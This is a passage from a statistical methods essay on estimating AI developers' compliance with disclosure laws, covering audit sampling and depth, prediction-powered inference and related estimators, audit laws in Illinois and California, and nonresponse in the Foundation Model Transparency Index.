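However, moving four audits from one group to the other reduces the variance by only about 2% compared with dividing the audits in proportion to group size, which would have meant 44 and 36. The gain would be larger if the groups differed more. If only 2% of the negative labels were wrong, the best division would be 63 and 17, which would reduce the variance by about 24%. But 17 audits is too few to confirm that a group is as reliable as it looks. Even if 10% of the 180 negative labels were wrong, a random 17 would include no errors about 15% of the time, and the researchers might conclude that the labels were perfect. Setting a minimum number of audits for each group guards against this.

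Ye and Yoganarasimhan found larger gains because their questions varied a lot in difficulty. They tested the method on a survey about economic behaviour, using answers from GPT-4o, and one about politics, using answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with dividing human answers equally between questions and ignoring the model, the method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, so it could reach the same accuracy with about a tenth fewer human answers. Most of the reduction came from moving people between questions. Using the model's predictions with an equal division reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%.

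Researchers have to guess the error rates before the audit begins. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict difficulty from earlier surveys, and researchers measuring compliance could use last year's audit or the documents on which they tested their scoring criteria. A bad guess makes the estimate of compliance less precise but doesn't bias it, because the researchers still know every selection probability. If every guess at $A$ is within a factor of two of the truth, the variance in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's setting is at most 12.5% above the best achievable.

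Researchers could also group developers by how confident the language model was in its label. Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe 2024 work by Fisch and colleagues that does this for a single estimate, a problem closer to measuring compliance than the one Ye and Yoganarasimhan study. Researchers would need to check whether the model made more mistakes when it was less confident. If it didn't, the estimate would again lose only precision.

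### Three depths of audit

The calculations so far assume that the audit label is correct, but what the label establishes depends on how thoroughly the auditors investigate. The audit that takes the least work is a fuller search of public documents. Two people independently search the developer's website, model repositories and archived pages in the developer's own language, and apply the written criteria to whatever they find. A developer that passes has published the required disclosures where a determined outsider could find them. The web label is meant to establish the same fact with less work.

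Auditors can also ask the developer for evidence. The developer may point them to a page they overlooked, as happened when Wright and colleagues emailed employers in New York, or provide the computing and revenue figures that determine whether a law applies to it. Its reply can change a failure to a pass or remove the developer from the calculation. But auditors often have to take the developer's word, and if it promised to publish a framework, they should not give it credit for sending them one privately.

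Auditors can inspect internal records to check whether the published documents are true. They might compare a report's summary of safety tests with the original results, or look for evidence that managers followed the company's framework before releasing a model. Many developers that pass audits that don't inspect internal records could fail this one. For example, a company might publish a complete framework on time, as it committed to do, but break its commitment to follow the framework by skipping the tests it describes.

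These audits measure different things, so their compliance shares aren't comparable. Auditors also need to examine every developer in the sample to the same depth. If they inspect Google's records but only search a start-up's website, the start-up faces an easier test, and the combined share has no clear meaning.

With a fixed budget, deeper audits mean a smaller sample. If searching for one developer's documents takes four hours, and requesting and checking evidence brings the total to 16, then 320 hours is enough for 80 document searches or 20 full audits. With 20 audits, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. A reasonable compromise is to search for all 80 developers' documents and then request evidence from a random 20 of them. Those 20 would be too few for a precise estimate on their own, but they would show whether the deeper audit often changes the result.

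### The New York State Comptroller's audit

Two sets of auditors can reach very different conclusions from the same documents. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had examined the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same set and, according to DLA Piper, found at least 17 potential instances of non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

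The department had not used the formal procedure in its own Enforcement Workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Its staff may therefore have checked only that a document existed and looked about right, while the state auditors compared it with the law's requirements.

A gap this wide would be much larger than the sampling error in most surveys. Suppose audits of the 220 positive web labels on the invented list found errors at the city's rate of one in 32. The researchers would conclude that about seven labels were wrong. At a rate of 17 in 32, they would conclude that about 117 were wrong. The estimated compliance share would differ by more than 27 points depending on who did the audit.

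The rate of 17 in 32 assumes that each instance involved a different company, which the published figures don't establish. Several instances could come from one company with a poor audit, and there could be more than 17, since the figure is given as "at least" 17. The instances are also potential violations, not confirmed ones. The state auditors were reviewing the department's work, not prosecuting employers, and the department declined to investigate all the instances fully, so many may never get a ruling. Some employers might have an explanation or use a tool that the law doesn't cover. The department maintains that there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the 17 instances are good evidence that its review missed things worth investigating.

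They also can't support an estimate for New York employers in general. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with posted audits. Checking only these companies is like auditing only the developers with positive web labels. Such a sample can reveal documents that fall short, but it leaves out compliant employers whose documents the original search missed and every employer that published nothing.

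Researchers studying AI developers should test the auditors as well as the web labels. A second team could repeat a random selection of the audits without seeing the first team's results. If the teams often disagree, the researchers should rewrite the criteria before auditing more developers. The comptroller's office recommended that the department use interviews, demonstrations of the software and reviews of its documentation, and the department agreed. Those methods would settle some disagreements, but they would also make the audit deeper and change what it measures.

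### Audits required by law

Academic researchers and nonprofits can rarely inspect a company's internal records, so they will have to rely on audits that governments require. Illinois will be the first US state to require them of large frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the duty begins.

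The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary. Researchers could then compare what the developer told the public with what the auditor found in its records, which isn't possible with any existing scorecard.

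Researchers should apply their own test to the deviations listed in the auditor's report as well as reading its overall verdict, because a developer could substantially comply while leaving out an item that a strict disclosure test requires. Redactions may hide some deviations. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although the law bars either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payments that depend on the result. If developers hire different auditors, some of the variation in their results may come from the auditors, as it did in New York.

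According to Mondaq, the law applies to any large frontier developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based, so it should cover nearly all of the largest developers. Researchers could therefore use the audresults of these audits for the group they would select with certainty anyway. The audits would be a poor guide to small developers, whose web labels may be wrong more often and for different reasons.

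From 2027, large developers must file statements with Illinois, and the state's emergency management agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed. This list will help researchers determine the denominator. If a company is on their own list of large developers but not on the state's, it may be out of scope or it may have failed to file, which carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. Researchers can then investigate which explanation is correct.

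California has passed a law regulating AI auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the bill became law in September 2026. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a public registry of AI auditors, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit, so researchers will not be able to tell from the registry alone which developers comply. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), set standards for audits conducted under state statutes. If the final law has a similar scope, it may apply to few audits of frontier developers until California requires them. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who regards the registry and a related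 bill on independent verification organisations as a first step towards such requirements.

Even so, researchers could use a public list of auditors to check whether California's developers were withholding audits, as some New York employers did. They could ask the registered auditors how many audits they had completed and compare the total with the number that companies had published.

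## Combining web data with the audited sample

After the audit, researchers have a reliable label for 80 of the 400 developers on the invented list and a web label of uncertain quality for all 400. The estimated compliance share is 55% from the web labels alone and 50% from the audited developers alone (40 of 80). The first estimate does not correct for the 16 web labels that the audit found to be wrong, and the second uses no information about the other 320 developers.

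The researchers decided in advance to audit 48 developers with positive web labels and 32 with negative ones, which calls for weights. The basic formulas are simpler without weights, so for now we treat the 80 audits as a single draw in which every developer had the same one-in-five chance of selection. This makes the methods for combining the web data with the audits easier to compare. Such a draw would include 44 positive web labels on average, and we treat the difference from 48 as chance.

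### Correcting the average error

Let $\hat y_i$ be developer $i$'s web label and $y_i$ its audit label, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true share for the list is the average web label plus the average error in the web labels. Researchers know the first part exactly, because every listed developer has a web label. They can estimate the second from the random sample. The result is the difference estimator:

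$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}} = \bar{\hat y}_{\text{list}} + \left(\bar y_s-\bar{\hat y}_s\right).$$

The bars are averages over the whole list or over the sample ($s$), so the part in brackets is the average error in the sample.

In the audit, 12 developers had a web label of yes but did not comply, so each contributes an error of −1. Four had a web label of no but did comply, so each contributes +1. The other 64 were labeled correctly and contribute 0. The average error is $-8/80$, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 55% minus 10 points, or 45%.

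Its standard error depends on how much the errors vary, not on how much compliance varies:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n}},$$

where $S_e^2$ is the variance of $y_i-\hat y_i$ in the sample. Here the variance is 0.192, compared with 0.253 for the audit labels themselves, so the standard error is 4.4 points instead of the 5.0 from the audits alone.

### Scaling the web labels

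The difference estimator takes web labels at face value. If a sample contains one positive label too many, it subtracts one whole compliant developer. But in the audit, 75% of developers with positive labels complied and so did 12.5% of those with negative labels. Swapping a negative label for a positive one therefore adds only 0.625 of a compliant developer on average. The regression estimator uses this smaller number:

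$$\hat\theta_{\text{reg}} = \bar y_s + \hat\beta\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{list}}-\bar{\hat y}_s\right), \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

When web labels are yes or no, $\hat\beta$ is the compliance rate among developers labeled yes minus the rate among those labeled no, which here is 0.625. Yes labels make up 60% of the audited sample but 55% of the list, so the estimate is the sample's compliance rate of 50% minus $0.625 \times 5$ percentage points, or 46.9%.

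The same answer comes from applying each group's compliance rate to the whole group:

$$0.55 \times 0.75 + 0.45 \times 0.125 = 0.469.$$

About 165 of the 220 developers with positive labels comply, as do about 22 or 23 of the 180 with negative labels.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, derive the variance of this estimator for a fixed list and a simple random sample. If $r$ is the correlation between web labels and audit labels, and $S_y^2$ the variance of the audit labels, it is

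$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_y^2}{n}\left(1-r^2\right).$$

Here $r^2$ is 0.375, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points and a 95% interval from about 39% to 55%.

Without web labels, researchers would need about 113 audits to reach that precision, 33 more than they carried out. At the four hours per audit assumed earlier, the web labels save 132 hours. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* gives a quick rule that $n$ observations become worth $n/(1-r^2)$. This rule gives 128 audits because it assumes an unlimited population. On a list of 400, each extra audit also leaves fewer developers unexamined, so 113 are enough.

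A gain of that size is optimistic compared with published results. The same paper tested predictions for 83 questions in two American surveys. On average, predictions from conventional machine-learning models helped as much as adding 7–12% more respondents, and those from language models helped less. Those models predicted people's opinions and health from facts such as age and income. A web label should help more because it is based on the kind of documents that auditors read, but how much more won't be known until an audit measures it.

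### Unequal chances of selection

When developers had different chances of selection, researchers divide each error by the developer's selection probability, $\pi_i$, just as they did with the audit labels. The difference estimator becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}\right].$$

In the actual design, the 12 wrong positive labels represent 55 on the whole list, and the four wrong negative labels represent 22.5. The 220 positive labels therefore correct to $220-55+22.5 = 187.5$, which is again 46.9% of 400. The standard error is 3.9 points, slightly below 4.0, because the researchers fixed the mix of labels in the audit.

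The unweighted 45% would be biased under this design, like the unweighted 50%, because every repeated draw would contain the same surplus of positive labels.

The weighted correction remains unbiased even if errors come in clusters, for instance because several subsidiaries use the same badly worded template. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026) notes that this holds however the errors depend on one another, when the selection probabilities are known. The paper is about maps, where neighbouring locations tend to have similar errors, but the argument relies only on the random draw. Clusters can still make the estimate less precise.

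### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) gave this approach the name many machine-learning researchers use, and illustrated it with examples from protein research, astronomy and ecology. Their method also handles medians and regression coefficients. A compliance share requires only an average, and they acknowledge that their formula for an average is the difference estimator.

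Mozer's *PPI is the Difference Estimator* shows that the match extends to PPI++, a later refinement that multiplies the predictions by a tuning number $\lambda$. PPI++ is the regression estimator with $\lambda$ in place of $\hat\beta$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 removes the predictions from the estimate.

The estimates are identical, but the standard errors may not be. Survey statisticians treat the 400 developers as fixed and only the choice of 80 as random. The usual PPI formula treats the developers themselves as random draws from an unlimited population, and treats the audited and unaudited ones as separate samples. The average web label then has a sampling error of its own, and the variance of the difference estimator is

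$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\hat y}^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}^2$ are the variances of the errors and the web labels.

Mozer considers the difference negligible in typical applications, with hundreds of trusted labels and thousands or tens of thousands of predictions. It matters here because the list is short and a fifth of it has been audited. The PPI formula gives the difference estimator a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 4.4 from the survey formula. The survey formula is the right one for estimating how many of these 400 developers met a duty on a particular date. The larger figure would suit a claim about developers in general, with these 400 treated as a sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover fixed populations in an appendix, so the mistake would be to use a default setting without checking its assumptions.

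A more sophisticated formula is unlikely to get much more precision from yes-or-no web labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with yes-or-no labels and a large sample, PPI++ with the best value of $\lambda$ attains the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. Emmenegger and colleagues tried to improve on PPI++ by learning from related questions how a model's scores correspond to human judgements. They show that this can help only if the relationship is curved, so it cannot help with yes-or-no labels, which take only two values and can always be fitted by a straight line. To get more precision from the same audits, researchers would need to keep richer web data, such as a score for each document or a separate answer to each criterion.

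### The Rogan–Gladen correction

To estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, many medical researchers use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It requires the test's sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of compliant developers that get a positive web label (36 of 40, or 0.90), and specificity is the share of noncompliant developers that get a negative one (28 of 40, or 0.70).

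If the true compliance share is $\theta$, the share of positive web labels should be

$$p = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1} = \frac{0.55+0.70-1}{0.90+0.70-1} = 41.7\%.$$

That is more than five points below the regression estimate, although both use the same audits. Both methods would have given 50% if the list had contained 60% positive labels, as the sample did, but the list's share was five points lower, and the methods adjust for that gap differently. With these error rates, a ten-point rise in compliance raises the share of positive labels by only six points, so the Rogan–Gladen correction converts the five-point gap in labels into an 8.3-point gap in compliance. The regression estimator, unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction,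 accounts for the fact that a random sample can contain a few extra positive labels by chance, so it moves the estimate by only 3.1 points.

All the methods use the same formula, 50% minus $\lambda$ times five points, with different values of $\lambda$. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, $\lambda$ is $1/J$, where $J$ is the denominator above, known as Youden's $J$.

| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimate | Standard error |
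|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0 | 50.0% | 5.0 points |
| Regression estimator | 0.625 | 46.9% | 4.0 points |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 45.0% | 4.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.67 | 41.7% | 6.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than ignoring the web labels. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it always has a higher variance than the basic PPI estimator when both use the same data, so its poor precision is not just a result of the invented numbers. They also found the correction less accurate than basic PPI in simulations.

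The choice of method matters much less if researchers sample by web label, as they did in the actual design. Once they weight the audits, the sample has the same mix of labels as the list, so there is no gap to interpret and all four methods give 46.9%.

### Borrowed error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when researchers have no audit of the developers they want to describe and must borrow error rates from elsewhere. Suppose compliance on the list rises to 80% and the web labels keep the same sensitivity and specificity. Of the 400 developers, 312 (78%) would be labeled compliant, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would turn that 78% into the correct 80%. Reusing the old compliance rates of 75% and 12.5% would give 61%. Those rates depend on how common compliance was when the researchers measured them, and a positive label is more likely to be right when most developers comply.

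*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction when matched human ratings are unavailable or too expensive, as long as the borrowed data represent the target and are large enough to estimate both error rates. Those estimates have margins of error too. When the researchers included that uncertainty in one of their own comparisons, the interval contained zero, so they could not report a difference.

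The error rates must also describe the same unit as the web labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, illustrates the correction only roughly, because it measured sensitivity for patterns of error and the correction requires sensitivity for single turns of a conversation. A study of disclosure would have the same mismatch if it tested a language model on individual documents and applied the resulting error rates to developers, which may each have a dozen documents.

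The greatest risk is that the error rates differ between the two settings. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by having language models grade Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions. One grader, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. In biology, using one set of error rates for both models confidently but wrongly ranked the worse model above the better one. The correction divides by $J$, so a small difference in error rates distorts the estimate much more when $J$ is low.

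A new reporting template for AI developers could easily change how often a language model misclassifies vague text as a real commitment. Fiedler advises measuring $J$ separately for each group before sharing error rates between them, but this requires new audits, which removes much of the benefit of sharing. Once researchers have a random audit of their own list, they have little reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen to the regression estimator.

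### What the estimates require

Inaccurate web labels do not bias the difference estimator, but other things can. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three conditions, which carry over to a compliance study as follows:

- The audited developers are a random sample of the list, with known selection probabilities.
- Every listed developer has a web label.
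- Nobody used the audited cases to build or adjust the web labels.

All the figures here assume that the auditors reached a verdict on all 80 selected developers. If they reached one mainly on developers with well-organised websites, where web labels are also more accurate, the correction would be too small. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of having a trusted label depended on the outcome itself, every method they tried was biased, including one that ignored the predictions. The figures describe only the 400 developers on the list.

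Researchers can meet the second condition even when a website blocks the scraper. They can give the developer a web label of "no", as long as they do the same for every blocked site, audited or not. Some of these labels will be wrong, but the audit will correct for the errors on average. Dropping the blocked developers would change the population that the estimate describes.

Researchers are most likely to break the third condition while trying to improve the labels. After the audit, they can see which 16 web labels were wrong, and they may be tempted to rewrite the language model's instructions until it gets those cases right. If the new labels match the audit for all 80 developers, the average error in the sample and its standard error are both zero. The estimate is then the share of positive labels among all 400 developers, with no allowance for mistakes among the 320 that nobody audited.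 Song and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this problem with data on American house prices. When they used the same houses to train the prediction model and to correct it, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

Sample splitting lets researchers learn from the audit without this problem. They could divide the 80 developers at random into four groups of 20, revise the instructions using three of the groups, relabel the whole list, and measure the errors on the fourth. They would then repeat this with each group left out in turn and average the four results. Every audit would help both to revise the instructions and to measure errors, but no version of the instructions would be tested on the audits used to revise it. A simpler option is to finalise the instructions on other documents before drawing the sample.

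Mozer also warns that providers often update commercial language models without notice. If one version labels the audited developers and a later version labels the rest, the errors in the sample are a poor guide to the errors in the rest. Researchers should therefore label the whole list in a single run and save the output.

The audit labels also have to be right, because the formulas treat them as true. Changing the result of one of the 48 audits of positive labels moves the regression estimate by about 1.1 points, and changing one of the other 32 moves it by about 1.4. If auditors had wrongly passed five of the 48, the estimate would be nearly six points too high, and the standard error would not reflect this. A good way to report this risk is to count how many labels would have to change to overturn a result, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does. For one of its comparisons,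 the number was seven out of 600.

### Weak labels and small samples

The difference estimator can be less precise than the audits alone. With yes-or-no labels, it improves on the audits only if compliance rates in the two label groups are more than 50 points apart. In the example, the gap is 62.5 points. If instead 29 of the 48 audited developers with positive labels and 10 of the 32 with negative labels had complied, the gap would be about 29 points. The difference estimator would then have a standard error of 6.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the audits alone. The regression estimator's standard error would be 4.8 points because it gives weak labels little influence, which makes it the safer default.

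However, the regression estimator relies on the audits to estimate the gap, and that estimate may be badly wrong when the audited sample is small. With 20 audits, the standard error would be nearly nine points even with labels as good as those in the example. The formula also becomes less reliable, since it depends on approximations that hold in large samples. If only eight of the 20 audited developers had negative labels, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all eight labels were correct, in which case the estimate would treat every negative label on the list as correct. With so few audits, researchers may do better to report an interval from the audits alone, using an exact method designed for small samples.

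### Shares near zero or one

When very few developers comply, even a low false positive rate can give the web labels more false passes than true ones. Suppose 8 of the 400 developers (2%) comply, and the language model correctly passes all eight but also passes 5% of the other 392. It would count about 28 developers (7%) as compliant, more than three times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme example from content moderation. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about half of the items it flags are mistakes.

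The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce impossible estimates here. With a specificity of 0.70, at least 30% of labels should be positive even if nobody complies. If only 25% were positive, the corrected compliance share would be −8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had the same problem when it used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and it replaced negative results with zero. This avoids an impossible estimate but adds no information. *Catching One in Five* describes a check that reported no errors in one set of data. No correction could recover the true rate from that result, because a check that misses most errors would report much the same whether errors were rare or common.

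When compliance is rare, an audit of 80 developers may miss it entirely. If eight developers on the list comply, there is about a 16% chance that none of them will be in the sample. The regression estimator would then give a compliance share of zero with a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. An exact calculation shows the uncertainty, since the list could contain as many as 13 compliant developers, about 3%, and a random sample of 80 would still miss them all more than 5% of the time. If the web labels mark only 28 developers as compliant, it makes sense to audit all 28 and sample the rest. The same problems arise when nearly all developers comply, because the sample may miss the few that don't.

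### Groups with different errors

A correction that is right for the whole list can be wrong for every group within it. Suppose half of the developers publish in English and half in other languages. In the English-language half, compliance is 70% according to the web labels but actually 50%. In the other half, wrong passes and missed documents cancel out, so the labelled and true rates are both 40%. The labels are therefore 10 points too high on average. Subtracting 10 points from the overall rate gives the correct total, 45%, but subtracting 10 points from each group's rate gives 60% and 30%, instead of 50% and 40%.

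Applying the same ten-point correction to each half gives 60% and 30%, so the English-language developers appear to be 30 points ahead when the real difference is 10. Mozer shows that this kind of bias equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, here 20 points, and that a larger audit does not reduce it. Researchers need to calculate a separate correction for each group they compare. With 40 audits in each half, and errors about as variable as in the main example, each group's standard error would be roughly six points. Researchers should therefore decide which comparisons matter before they divide up the audits.

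### Stopping when the result looks good

Audits take weeks, and a regulator that hopes to announce majority compliance might recalculate the interval after every few audits and stop as soon as the entire interval is above 50%. But the 95% guarantee applies only to a single calculation made at a time fixed in advance. Each extra check adds another chance of being misled by a lucky run. With five evenly spaced checks in a large population, the chance that at least one interval misses the true share rises from 5% to about 14%.

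The simplest remedy is to choose the number of audits beforehand and keep to it. Statisticians have also developed intervals that remain valid however often people check the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) combines such intervals with a method for choosing which cases to audit as the work proceeds.

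Their method takes cases one at a time. Several language models score each case, and the researchers decide at random whether a person should check it. At first, every case has the same chance of being checked. Once people have checked at least 30, the researchers use those cases to train a model that identifies which kinds are hardest to predict, and they give later cases of those kinds a higher chance. No case's chance falls below a set minimum. The method weights each audited case according to its chance of selection, as in the formula for unequal probabilities, and uses the data to set how much to rely on the predictions, much as the regression estimator does.

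The intervals come from an imaginary betting game. For each possible value of the compliance share, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every value for which the gambler has not yet reached $20. Because the 5% limit covers the entire game, researchers can check the interval after every audit and stop whenever they like.

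In simulations with 10,000 cases and a true share of 50%, the method needed an average of 620 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide. Its closest competitor needed 734, and PPI with uniform auditing needed 880. The intervals contained the true share throughout the process in more than 95% of 500 runs. This held when Gao and colleagues biased the language models, made their errors highly correlated, or made them all fail on the same 8% of cases.

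Gao and colleagues then used three real datasets that people had already labelled, revealing a label only when the method selected that item. The table shows the average number of human labels needed for an interval ten points wide.

| Data | What they estimated | New method | Best competitor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often a DeepSeek model agreed with people's preferences | about 870 | about 1,100 | 21% |
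| AllSides | Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Misinfo | Share of headlines that were misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

In one simulation relevant to both adaptive and non-adaptive audits, sending people the cases on which the language models disagreed most was markedly worse than choosing cases at random. Choosing the cases where the models were least certain was no better than random. Using earlier audits to learn where human labels were hard to predict saved about 10%.

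Being able to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. After all 10,000 simulated cases, with about 2,000 human labels, the interval was 5.4 points wide on average. An ordinary interval from the same method, calculated once at the end, was 3.4 points wide.

The method would be a poor choice for the invented list. It treats cases as draws from an unlimited population, so its interval doesn't account for how much of a short list has been checked. Even its best result on real data took 483 human labels, more than the 400 developers on the list. A simple random sample of 196 of those developers gives an interval of the same width without any web labels. Adaptive auditing is better suited to populations of many thousands, such as the model pages on Hugging Face. Gao and colleagues also assume that the population stays the same during the audit, which would be false if developers published missing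 documents after hearing about the audit. They further assume that human labels contain no mistakes, which the two reviews of New York's bias audits give good reason to doubt.

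## Handling developers that do not respond

Every estimate so far relies on the auditors reaching a verdict on all 80 developers in the sample. But some developers won't answer the auditors' questions, and others will have documents the auditors can't open. Researchers have to decide what to record for these developers, and the easiest choice, a zero, is often wrong.

### What a zero can mean

Researchers may record a zero for a developer that published nothing, one whose publications they could not access, or one that did not answer a request for evidence. Only a developer that published nothing has clearly failed a disclosure test.

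Documents can be inaccessible for ordinary reasons, such as a website that blocks visitors from abroad, a dead link, or a language nobody on the team reads. Sometimes the obstacle is itself a failure to disclose. For example, a framework that only paying customers can open is hardly "clearly and conspicuously" published, as California's SB 53 requires.

An unanswered email matters only if the verdict depends on the answer. If the auditors have found a complete framework on the developer's website, the developer passes whether or not it replies. If a thorough search has found nothing, some doubt remains without a reply, because the developer might have pointed the auditors to a page they missed, as employers did in the New York hiring study. Replies matter most for facts that are seldom in public documents, such as a company's revenue, how much computation it used, or exactly when it published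 a page.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that distinguish some of these cases. The index documents AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. "None found" means the researchers found no public information, "None" means they confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" means the question did not fit the agent. A compliance study could use the same labels and add one for documents that researchers know about but can't open.

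Evaluators usually need the developer's word to confirm that a disclosure doesn't exist, and developers sometimes give it. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. With these acknowledgments, evaluators can be more confident that a zero score reflects a missing disclosure rather than one they failed to find.

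### Who answered the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in late April 2025 and asked each for a report on its main AI model. The 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies agreed and had four weeks to write their reports, or up to six with an extension. The researchers prepared reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out, bringing the number of scored companies to 13.

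The other ten received no score, and Wan and colleagues name only nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, which is a dispute about who belongs in the population. Another company's team was too busy, so a shorter form or a later deadline might have worked. A third considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses, and reminders would probably not have changed its decision.

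The table groups the 13 scores by who prepared the report. Most come from the paper, and those for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The table uses the higher ones because they reproduce the paper's overall average of 40.69.

| Who prepared the report | Scores out of 100 | Average |
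|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54.1 |
| The researchers | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25.0 |

If the index had covered only the seven companies that agreed to take part, its average would have been 54 instead of 41. The difference may not all be nonresponse bias, because the researchers also got their information about the other companies in a different way.

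Companies that wrote their own reports could release information for the first time, such as an unpublished organisation chart that no outsider could have found. For 59% of the indicators about data, computing and other resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model and 22% for those about its use. The rules also gave credit to a company that said it lacked some information and named the business that held it. A company that writes nothing has little chance of earning a point that way.

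Companies' effort after the first round of scoring also affected their results. The researchers sent all 13 companies their initial scores and invited corrections. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures for about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had not written their own reports but took part at this stage, have an average score of 39, compared with 18 for the other four companies without their own reports.

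Some of the gap probably reflects real openness. Wan and colleagues compared the groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something the researchers could have found themselves, such as the model's weights or a guide to responsible use. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 of the six points, and the others 3.5. All 13 companies earned the points for a change log and terms of use, so the whole difference comes from the other four indicators. This evidence is weak, especially because releasing a model's weights is as much a business decision as a disclosure.

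The type of company matters too. All four of the scored companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) wrote their own reports, and they average 68. Among the other nine, the three that wrote reports average 35.7 and the six that did not average 25.0. The gap between companies that wrote reports and those that did not is therefore 29 points across all 13 companies, but 11 points among these nine, which are more alike.

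The six companies that declined but were still scored do not represent everyone who declined, because the researchers picked them for their importance. If the ten unscored companies resembled these six, the average for all 23 would be about 34. With no assumption about the ten, the average could be anywhere from 23 to 66.

Researchers could measure nonresponse bias more cleanly by scoring every developer from public documents before contacting any of them. They could then compare the initial scores of developers that later replied with those of developers that did not. Any rise in scores after contact would show how much the request had changed what developers disclosed.

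That order also helps auditors apply the cut-off date, because asking a company for evidence can cause it to publish that evidence. In the White House study, eleven of sixteen companies had published nothing that earned credit for protecting model weights. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the thirteen companies they assessed disclosed such measures, and they credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The companies and criteria differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A developer that posts its framework the day after an auditor's email is more open than before, but it had not complied on the cut-off date. Auditors should therefore save copies of a developer's website before they contact the developer.

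### Searching on behalf of silent companies

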